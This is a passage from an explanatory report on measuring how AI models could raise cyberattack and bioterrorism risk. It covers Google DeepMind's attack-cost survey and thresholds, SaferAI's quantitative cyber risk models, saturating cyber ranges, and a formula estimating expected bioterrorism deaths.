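2. Ten offensive security experts at Google each took two of these attacks and estimated what every stage would cost to repeat, in working days and in direct expenses such as hardware. They had to assume that the attacker was as skilled as a typical Google security expert and used no AI.
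3. A second expert commented on each estimate, or made a separate one for comparison, and the experts could then revise their figures.
4. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into money, using a salary of $500,000. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the total cost of an attack.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost | Average cost |
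|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Weaponisation, the preparation of the tools for an attack, is the most common bottleneck and takes the largest share of the cost. The average of $525,000 for the last stage is misleading because SolarWinds accounts for nearly all of it. Without that attack, the average falls to $16,500.

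The remaining question is where AI would reduce these costs. If wᵢ is the share of the total cost that stage i takes, and rᵢ is the fraction of that stage's cost that AI removes, then

total saving = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇

Based on the average shares in the table, an AI model that halved the cost of weaponisation and reconnaissance would make an attack about 28 per cent cheaper, while one that made installation free would save only 3 per cent. This is a good reason to test models mainly on the expensive stages.

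But a bottleneck in this sense may not stop anyone. With seven stages, the average share of the cost is 14 per cent, so a stage can be cheaper than average and still count as a bottleneck. The estimates also describe a skilled professional's costs. The criminals in the hospital example lack a skilled intruder, so they might be unable to carry out the exploitation stage, even though a Google expert could do it for a modest sum.

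The cost estimates also leave out the chance of failure, because the experts priced attacks that had succeeded. Suppose an attempt costs $100,000 and one in 20 succeeds, so each success costs $2 million on average. An AI model that is good at hiding from defenders might reduce the cost of an attempt by only 5 per cent, to $95,000, but double the success rate to one in ten. Each success would then cost $950,000, less than half as much as before, but the survey would capture only the 5 per cent reduction and make the model look almost harmless.

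### The first tests, in early 2025

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the skills that matter at the bottlenecks with 50 hacking puzzles from the security company Pattern Labs. The company had kept the puzzles private, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some involved a flaw in a single system, while others required the model to avoid detection or attack a small simulated network.

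They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and allowed it 30 commands per puzzle. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made simple errors in its commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not yet give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

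The model did best at operational security, or staying hidden, with a success rate of 40 per cent. Its success rate was 30 per cent in malware development, 11 per cent in reconnaissance and 6 per cent in exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues link operational security mainly to installation and to command and control, the two lowest-cost stages in their survey, which together make up less than 10 per cent of an average attack's cost. By these figures, the model was best at the work where it would save attackers least, though staying hidden may matter a great deal to whether an attack succeeds.

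The researchers planned to measure how long a model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets, and to combine these into a "cost differential score". They published only success rates and a heat map of potential savings. A 30 per cent success rate on malware puzzles doesn't mean that malware becomes 30 per cent cheaper, so experts still have to judge how much money a model would save an attacker.

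### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths through which a model could cause severe harm. The level is then "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so". This resembles a minimal cut set in a fault tree, but it covers only the model's contribution, not the failures of defence.

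A model reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This definition doesn't include any specific capabilities, so Google DeepMind uses the attack chains when deciding which test results imply that much harm.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes the procedure. One or two experts estimated the cost of every stage of each of more than ten highly damaging attacks. The company also estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate, which is roughly the r in the formula above. It used these estimates to interpret the test results and to judge how well its safeguards would work. The report doesn't give the numbers, or estimate how many more attacks would follow if attacks became, say, 30 per cent cheaper.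 Without such a figure, nobody can convert a saving into an amount of harm, and SaferAI's numerical models are an attempt to fill that gap.

By then the original puzzles were becoming too easy. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. That put it above the alert threshold, which is set below the critical level so that the company knows when a model may soon reach it. Google DeepMind had expected this and developed 13 harder challenges with the same outside company. Each simulates a complete, multi-stage attack, and together they cover all seven chains. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

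The new challenges fix a weakness, because a model that can do each stage separately may still fail to combine them. A model that succeeds at each of four stages 90 per cent of the time will complete all four in only about 66 per cent of attempts. But the result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Google DeepMind's own theory is that AI is dangerous because it makes stages cheaper, and attackers can save money by using a model for the stages it can do and doing the rest themselves. A model could therefore fail all 13 challenges and still make real attacks much cheaper, and the 11 hard puzzles the tested model solved are evidence that it might.

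These results come from an earlier generation of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also passed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level, according to a copy of its model card analysed by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. Meta's tests showed that by July 2026 other companies' models could complete some simulated attacks across several machines. Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again presents cyber threat models before assessing the model against the critical level.

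### Old attacks and stronger models

Scenarios based on recorded attacks, such as WannaCry and the attack on Ireland's health service, are hard to dismiss as science fiction. But the records only show what people did with weaker models or with none. Hackers asked early models for research and better emails partly because that was what those models could do. All 13 attacks in the survey date from 2010 to 2023, before AI could carry out much of an intrusion on its own. If a later model can do so cheaply, a criminal group might attack thousands of small clinics in the same week. No group has had the staff to do this, so the records contain no such attack.

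Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, so they propose to keep updating the chains, bottlenecks and tests. They also anticipate changes to some extent by favouring attacks that AI would probably make easier. Even old cost figures can help with this selection, since they show which attacks have been rare only because they were expensive.

This answers part of the objection. The method should be good at finding familiar attacks that are about to become cheap to carry out. It is less likely to find new kinds of attack, because it chooses scenarios from recorded ones. Google DeepMind's later estimates of what AI could foreseeably automate look further ahead, but they are expert forecasts, so scenarios based on them depend less on the record of real attacks that made the method attractive.

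The record of AI use is incomplete even for the present, because it comes from a dataset on how known hacking groups, organised and usually state-backed, used Gemini. It would omit criminals Google hasn't identified and anyone running a freely downloadable model on their own computer. Groups like the one in the hospital example could easily be missing for both reasons.

When Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards are good enough, its current framework says it may also consider how often people have tried to misuse models at the same capability level and how severe the incidents were. It may accept weaker safeguards if the data suggest that attempts are unlikely. This is reasonable for a capability that has been widely available for years, but a new capability may have few recorded incidents only because few people have had access to it.

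Google also controls most of the evidence. It holds the record of AI use, employs the ten experts and decides whether a model has reached the critical level. A review of the framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The survey is an exception because Rodriguez and colleagues published its method and average costs. Outside researchers could repeat it with experts who don't work for Google, and assume an attacker with a criminal group's skills and wages, to see whether the same stages are still the expensive ones.

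## SaferAI's cyber models: nine scenarios with numbers

Google DeepMind's survey estimates what an attack costs the attacker, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much damage to expect. The research organisation SaferAI tried to estimate this in two papers it published in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps:

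1. Select the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that analysts can estimate, including the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate the baseline risk, which is the risk with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how each factor changes when attackers use a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the yearly damage.

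*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The results are risk models in the strict sense, with scenarios, probabilities and consequences.

### Choosing the nine

Murray and colleagues describe every attack by its attacker, target and method. They classify attackers on a scale from the American research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). They take their targets from American and British government lists of critical sectors, which they sort into four groups. Hospitals share a group with banks and IT companies because all of them have money and sensitive data.

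For methods, SaferAI started from Google DeepMind's seven attack chains. It found these incomplete because some, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack, so it worked with cybersecurity experts to write fuller sequences.

Five levels of attacker, four groups of target and seven methods would already give 140 combinations. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common in the past and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped near-duplicates and attacks that AI would hardly make easier. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list over several rounds.

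| | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lone amateur (OC1) | Small firms, regional banks | Redirects the payment of a real invoice |
| 2 | One to three criminals (OC2) | Clinics, law firms, schools | Buys stolen passwords, takes data and threatens to publish it |
| 3 | One to three criminals (OC2) | Small and medium-sized firms | Steals passwords by phishing and sells them to other criminals |
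| 4 | About ten professionals (OC3) | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Floods a service with traffic, sometimes for a ransom |
| 5 | About ten professionals (OC3) | Small and medium-sized firms | Breaks in through a software flaw, steals data and scrambles files |
| 6 | About ten professionals (OC3) | Large firms | The same |
| 7 | Leading state-level group (OC4) | Regional electricity company | Cuts off power to tens of thousands of customers |
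| 8 | Leading state-level group (OC4) | Electricity company serving several states | Cuts off power to about a million customers |
| 9 | Top unit of a leading state (OC5) | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Steals designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do 7 and 8. Murray and colleagues paired them to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

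Favouring common attacks has the same drawback as Google DeepMind's records, and Murray and colleagues accept that entirely new AI-enabled attacks would need a different approach. They also measure all harm in US dollars, which makes the scenarios comparable but means that the stroke patient in the hospital example would count only as a financial cost, if at all. A hospital regulator would need a second model to count deaths.

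### From attempts to dollars

Each of the nine models has the same basic form:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The analysts estimate the probability of success by going through the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as gaining access to a network or moving from one computer to another. They include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. They then estimate the chance that each one succeeds, given that the attacker has got that far, and multiply these chances.

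The hospital attack shows how this works. All the numbers below are invented. Criminals make 200 attempts a year, each attempt has four steps, and a successful attack costs the hospital 2 million dollars.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get a password from an employee | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Move through the network unnoticed | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reach the clinical systems | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Destroy the backups and scramble the files | 0.3 | 0.5 |
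| **All four steps** | **0.03** | **0.105** |
| Successes a year | 6 | 21 |
| Damage a year | $12 million | $42 million |

The third step doesn't change because it depends on whether the wards share a network with the billing office, which a better AI model can't change. No single step becomes more than about 1.7 times as likely to succeed, but the damage is 3.5 times as high because the improvements multiply.

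Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to work out how much each step contributes to the increase. In a model that only multiplies its steps together, this amounts to comparing the logarithms of the improvements. In this example, the last step accounts for 41 per cent of the increase, the second for 32 per cent and the first for 27 per cent. If these numbers were real, protecting the backups would be a good place to start.

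### Where the baseline numbers come from

Murray and colleagues publish the full baseline for scenario 5, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and it shows how much guesswork the method needs. To count the attackers, they start with about 700 affiliates, which are criminals who rent their software from a larger ransomware operation. They get that figure by assuming that the three largest operations have 150 affiliates each and five others have 50 each. They assume that about 200 of the 700 are groups of around ten people. They count 40 per cent of these groups as targeting firms of this size, 40 per cent of those as both stealing and encrypting data, and 29 per cent of those as breaking in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups.

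SaferAI estimated the yearly number of attempts per group in three ways. The estimate was at most 150 based on the staff time an attack takes, 350 based on past numbers of victims, and 400 based on the income a group needs to stay together. SaferAI settled on 200.

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

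Gaining access succeeds 60 per cent of the time, running malicious code 50 per cent, obtaining an administrator's rights 70 per cent, spreading through the network 65 per cent and scrambling the files 80 per cent. Multiplying these gives the attack an overall success rate of about 11 per cent, close to the rough 10 per cent that Murray and colleagues use elsewhere. About 30 per cent of victims then pay the ransom.

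With the most likely values, ten groups make 2,000 attempts a year, of which about 200 succeed technically. The number of attempts ranges from 75, with low values for both the number of groups and the attempts per group, to 20,000 with high values for both. The range is this wide even before accounting for AI, because criminals don't disclose how many of them there are or how often they fail.

One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and Murray and colleagues usually accepted the corrections. They acknowledge that an expert who starts from a finished model may be reluctant to change its numbers much. But anyone who thinks there are 2,000 affiliates rather than 700 can change the number and see how the result changes, which is impossible with a threshold such as "significant uplift".

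### Asking experts about AI

Murray and colleagues next had to connect these factors to something measurable in an AI model. They examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, the set of puzzles that Meta also uses, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Both were still hard for the best models of late 2025, and the analysts could rank the tasks in each by difficulty.

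Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people), so the models estimate how much AI helps with invoice fraud partly from its ability to solve hacking puzzles. Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation.

SaferAI's method for turning a score into a level on the scale is also crude. For example, the best BountyBench agent they knew of had solved five tasks, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

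SaferAI estimated the uplift using expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probability estimates from specialists. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts assumed that attackers had a model able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters and made a second round of estimates.

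The experts discussed obstacles that no benchmark covers. Some argued that new criminals mainly lack reputation and contacts rather than technical skill. The ransomware operation LockBit, for instance, had asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others replied that AI would help weaker groups most, or that it would do the slow technical work and so let existing groups attack more often.

A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and the whole process takes weeks or months, so the experts covered only scenario 5. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

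Both the humans and the language model estimated scenario 5, and their probabilities for the steps of the attack differed by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's figures were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiply, so in some cases the humans predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the language model did.

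The language model also gave narrower ranges, and it sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, which makes no sense when the more capable one can do everything the other can. Human experts made mistakes too. One, apparently without noticing, gave an estimate for the scenario with AI that was a third of the baseline. The gap in total risk matters more than these mistakes, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on the estimator that gave the lower figures, and nobody knows which estimator is more accurate.

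### Monte Carlo simulation

The last step is to combine all these uncertain estimates. Multiplying the most likely values isn't enough, as the hospital example shows. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether criminals make 100, 200 or 400 attempts a year, or whether a successful attack costs 0.5, 2 or 8 million dollars, and considers each value equally likely. Without AI, 3 per cent of attempts succeed, so the possible yearly damage is:

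| | $0.5 million each | $2 million each | $8 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | $1.5 million | $6 million | $24 million |
| 200 attempts | $3 million | $12 million | $48 million |
| 400 attempts | $6 million | $24 million | $96 million |

The middle values still give 12 million dollars, but the average of the nine results is 24.5 million, because the high results are much further above 12 million than the low ones are below it. Reporting only the 12 million would leave out both the higher average and the one-in-nine chance of losing 96 million.

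With ten factors instead of two, even three values for each would give 59,049 combinations, and experts give continuous ranges rather than three values. A **Monte Carlo simulation** avoids working through every combination. A computer draws a random value for each factor, with likelier values drawn more often, and calculates the damage. It repeats this thousands of times, and the results show how likely each level of damage is. If 900 of 10,000 runs produce damage above 50 million dollars, the model gives a 9 per cent probability of damage above that level.

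Murray and colleagues first fit a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities they use a type of curve whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

For each draw, the computer picks one expert at random and takes the value of every factor from that expert's curves. An expert who expects AI to help greatly with breaking in may also expect it to help with everything afterwards, and mixing experts' answers within a draw would lose that connection.

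### What the models found

With the AI capabilities of late 2025, seven of the nine models estimated more expected damage than the baseline. The increase was largest for the lone amateur who redirects invoices, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. When Murray and colleagues assumed an AI that could solve nearly every task in both benchmarks, the estimates rose significantly again.

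Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and different factors drove the increase in different scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. AI led to many more successful ransomware attacks on small firms but only a few more on large ones, so those two scenarios gave no clear sign that AI lets criminals target larger victims.

Two risk models, ransomware against large firms and state espionage, showed less damage with the AI of late 2025 than without it. The language model's rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges.

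This can lower the result even when the most likely value stays the same. Suppose the baseline estimate is at least 50 attempts, most likely 200 and at most 800, which gives an average of 275. If the estimator keeps 200 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 150–250, the average falls to 200. The number of attacks appears to drop by more than a quarter because the estimator was more confident. Readers can therefore learn very little from the direction of the change in these two scenarios.

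Uncertainty grew with AI capability in almost every model. The experts had seen what the AI of 2025 could do but had to imagine an AI that solved every task. In scenario 5, some of their estimates were so skewed that the average increase was above the range containing the middle half of the results. A minority of very bad outcomes therefore accounted for much of the expected damage. Murray and colleagues' error bars cover only that middle half, so even if a model is accurate, the true value will fall outside them half the time.

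Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates of how many times worse a scenario gets are therefore less useful than the ranking of factors within it, and in eight of the nine scenarios even that ranking depends on the language model.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Treating related steps as independent can also cause a large error, as in the hospital example. Without AI, getting a password and reaching the clinical systems each succeed half the time. If the two are independent, both succeed in 25 per cent of attempts. But a hospital that never trains its staff may also never have separated its networks. If the hospitals with the first weakness are exactly the ones with the second, the two steps are perfectly correlated and both succeed in 50 per cent of attempts. The yearly damage then doubles from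 12 to 24 million dollars, although each step's success rate is unchanged.

The correct rule for two steps A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

If the steps are perfectly correlated, the second probability is 1 instead of 0.5. Murray and colleagues follow this rule, so their chain of steps doesn't have to be independent. The rule works only if the experts picture the kind of victim whose defences have already failed once. An expert who gives the success rate for an average firm reintroduces the assumption of independence without anyone noticing.

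The other factors have less protection, because the simulation draws the number of attempts independently of the damage from each success, except for any link captured by the shared benchmark and the shared expert. In the table of nine results, suppose that attackers make 400 attempts when a successful attack causes 8 million dollars in damage, 200 when it causes 2 million and 100 when it causes half a million. Then only the three results on the diagonal can occur, and the average rises from 24.5 to 36.5 million dollars.

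### Attackers and defenders who react

When SaferAI presented the work on an online forum, a critic argued that the number of attempts may soar if an attack becomes very profitable. The critic added that if losses become large enough, firms will improve their defences, and attackers will already have hit the easiest victims. In the critic's view, leaving out such effects matters more than how carefully anyone estimates the individual steps.

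The hospital example supports the critic, because the final estimate depends more on how criminals and hospitals react than on whether a step succeeds 50 or 60 per cent of the time. The model predicted 42 million dollars of damage a year when criminals use AI. That rises to 84 million if criminals respond to their success by doubling their attempts, and falls to about 17 million if hospitals move their backups out of reach, so that the last step succeeds only 20 per cent of the time.

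SaferAI's researchers largely agreed. They think the biggest drawback of their models is probably that the behaviour of attackers and defenders is fixed. They could link the factors with copulas, which describe mathematically how uncertain quantities vary together, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of every link. Poor estimates might leave the model no better than before.

The critic suggested a simpler method, showing experts everything known about an AI model and asking them how much damage to expect in a year. Experts could then take the reactions into account in their own way. The researchers replied that people find narrow questions easier to answer, and that with a broad question each expert may have a different scenario in mind. They also want to know which factors the risk comes from, and a single total wouldn't show that.

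The researchers had found it easier to reach agreement on the narrow questions, but the critic didn't see this as an advantage. The critic argued that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the steps, and the model doesn't show that disagreement. This seems right, unless the experts are picturing different attacks. The researchers would like to collect estimates of both the steps and the total, and use the totals to find where their models are unrealistic. That would be worth the expense, because a large gap between the experts' total and the one calculated from the steps would show that the model had left out something the experts think is important.

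### Do such numbers inform or mislead?

SaferAI argues for quantifying risk partly by pointing to other industries. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can't enforce a limit like that unless somebody estimates the risk, and SaferAI hopes its models will eventually help them set limits for AI.

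Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and nothing happens, its builders have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any outcome. This argument is strong in principle, but the baseline for scenario 5 is so uncertain that real damage could double without contradicting it, and even a clear increase might have causes other than AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge how little data exists on harm directly traceable to AI.

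The main danger in publishing the numbers is the quantitative bias that Touzet and colleagues warn about. The methodology paper gives an example of a claim the method should eventually support: if a model reaches a certain score, we can be 90 per cent confident that the expected yearly damage exceeds a billion dollars. The cyber paper advises against relying on its exact figures, but a hurried official could easily remember a claim like this and miss the warning.

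The history of nuclear safety gives some support to both sides. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was fiercely criticized, and the American nuclear regulator withdrew part of its endorsement in 1979. But the study had drawn attention to small failures that could combine into a serious accident, and the Three Mile Island accident happened this way that same year. The study's description of how accidents happen proved more useful than its overall risk estimates. However, reactor engineers had records of component failures and faced no adversary.

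The numbers are probably worth publishing if people use them to find the assumptions that matter most, as Murray and colleagues intend. They aren't yet good enough to show that a particular AI model is safe to release.

### When the indicators run out

SaferAI chose benchmarks that the best AI models couldn't yet solve, because a benchmark is a useful indicator only while models still fail some of it. Once models solve every task, the benchmark is saturated, and the risk model gives the same estimate for a model that barely completes the hardest task as for one that is far more capable.

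This is already happening with Cybench. The best score that Murray and colleagues used in late 2025 was 55 per cent. By July 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 97 per cent of the puzzles, although it had ten attempts at each and SaferAI's scale assumes only one. Any more capable model will be at or near the top of the scale, where the experts were least certain.

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, are an obvious replacement because they test several steps of an attack together, but they are becoming saturated too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had two ranges in early 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the easier one, but AISI found that it got stuck in the other. AISI reported that a newer version of the model soon completed both.

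AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

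Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". Twelve successes in twelve attempts make a true success rate below about 78 per cent unlikely on this network. But the range went from complete failure to complete success between one OpenAI model and the next, so it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, or by how much.

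The test conditions limit what the result implies about real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In the hospital example, the result is a good reason to raise the success rates for moving through the network and destroying the backups if nobody is monitoring the network, but it is weaker evidence if staff would notice the intruder and disconnect the machines.

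It may affect the number of attempts just as much. Thesis9 reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated 50 dollars in computing. SaferAI limited each group to 150 attacks a year, assuming that an average attempt takes one person about five days. If an AI model does most of that work for 50 dollars, the limit no longer applies, and a group may be held back only by its reluctance to attract police attention.

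Criminals would still need access to such a model without its safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has this access, because people had bypassed the safeguards of even the best models. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. If only one in ten of the 200 attempts on hospitals involved an unrestricted AI model, those 20 attempts would produce 2.1 successes and the other 180 would produce 5.4, so the yearly damage would be 15 million dollars instead of 42 million. Better evidence about safeguards would then improve the estimate more than another test of hacking skill.

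Some tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, and none of the "Elite" ones. Evaluators can also update a test with newer flaws. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the consultancy noze, the model scored 100 per cent on a benchmark called ExploitBench but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

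A renewed test measures progress again, but its scores can't be used with the existing risk estimates. SaferAI's experts estimated what it would mean for attackers to have an AI that could solve particular tasks. A score of 39 per cent on different tasks can't be translated into risk until experts have gone through the estimates again. If this takes two months and the new test is useful for only six, the risk model will be out of date for a third of the time.

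## Biological weapons: from test results to expected deaths

Terrorists have never started an epidemic, so analysts can't base their estimates on past victims, as SaferAI could partly do for cyberattacks because criminals break into companies all the time. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of only nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Analysts therefore have to build an estimate from things they can study separately, such as how many people have the necessary skills and how deadly natural epidemics are.

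### Known weapons and new ones

The analyst first has to decide whose attack to model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) sets separate thresholds for known and new weapons, which Anthropic calls "non-novel" and "novel".

A model crosses the known-weapon threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model crosses the new-weapon threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose absence currently stops most attempts to develop such weapons.

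| | Known weapon | New weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with basic technical training | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| Bottleneck | Skills that specialists already have | Recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| What the AI must do | Help significantly | Do the specialist's job, from design to use |
| Severity | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

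Anthropic doesn't name the bottleneck for known weapons, but its wording implies that people with basic training lack practical skill.

AI help for novices and AI help for well-funded teams need separate risk models because they increase the risk in different ways. Millions of people have a science degree, and almost none of them could make a biological weapon, so an AI model that helped a small fraction of them would greatly increase the number of people able to attack. Few well-funded teams would want to develop a new weapon, but one success could be far deadlier than a novice's attack. The two also need different tests. A developer can give novices an AI model and measure whether they complete more laboratory work, but the result is little evidence of whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist.

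A model can also cross one threshold without the other. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the new-weapon threshold used to cover any AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. In August, Anthropic said its models may already give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new wording. Meta changed its rules in the opposite direction, from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute". Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, since replacing a specialist is a more definite test than helping significantly. But readers who see that a model is below the threshold need to know which version was used.

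### Six factors

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, models one pathway within the known-weapon threat model. An individual, or a group of up to five people, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He chose small groups because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. His formula is

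expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

He estimates the first four factors separately for biologists with a laboratory PhD, for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and for everyone else with enough money to try.

| Factor | PhDs | Graduates | Others | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | American degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
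| L: could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Earlier expert estimates, a survey, error rates in other skilled work |
| O: could also succeed outside a proper laboratory without being stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% | Databases of past plots, the survey |
| R: would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Case studies, rates of other rare violence, the survey |
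| E: the attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Mostly private conversations with experts |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Records of natural epidemics |

The evidence on L conflicts. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55 to 75 per cent chance of success, while Righetti's survey implied about 11 per cent for PhDs. The chance of success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the time required doubles, so only 8 per cent of those who put in a month would still be working after a year. Yet the survey implies that these people account for most of the graduates' successes.

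Righetti raises his estimate of O from about 20 per cent, his figure for the general population, because someone who succeeds at the laboratory work is probably unusually capable and so more likely to manage the rest. This avoids the mistake of treating related steps as independent. His text gives the adjusted figure as 50 per cent, but his table uses 26 per cent. His summary tables also label O as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", although the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.

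R is the hardest to estimate. Case studies suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, while Righetti's comparison with plots to kill American presidents suggests about 0.1. Public records also miss attempts that the police stopped quietly. For one poison, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people intend to use it. If the records undercount people who intend to start an epidemic as badly, the final estimate is more than 30 times too low.

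The multiplication goes as follows.

| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work | Could carry out the attack | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 150,000 | 30,000 | 19,500 | 0.00585 |
| Graduates | 20 million | 200,000 | 52,000 | 0.00156 |
| Others | 200 million | 100,000 | 26,000 | 0.00026 |
| **Total** | | | **97,500** | **0.00767** |

One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.00767 × 0.2, or about 0.15 per cent. That is roughly one epidemic every 650 years. Multiplying the yearly chance by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year.

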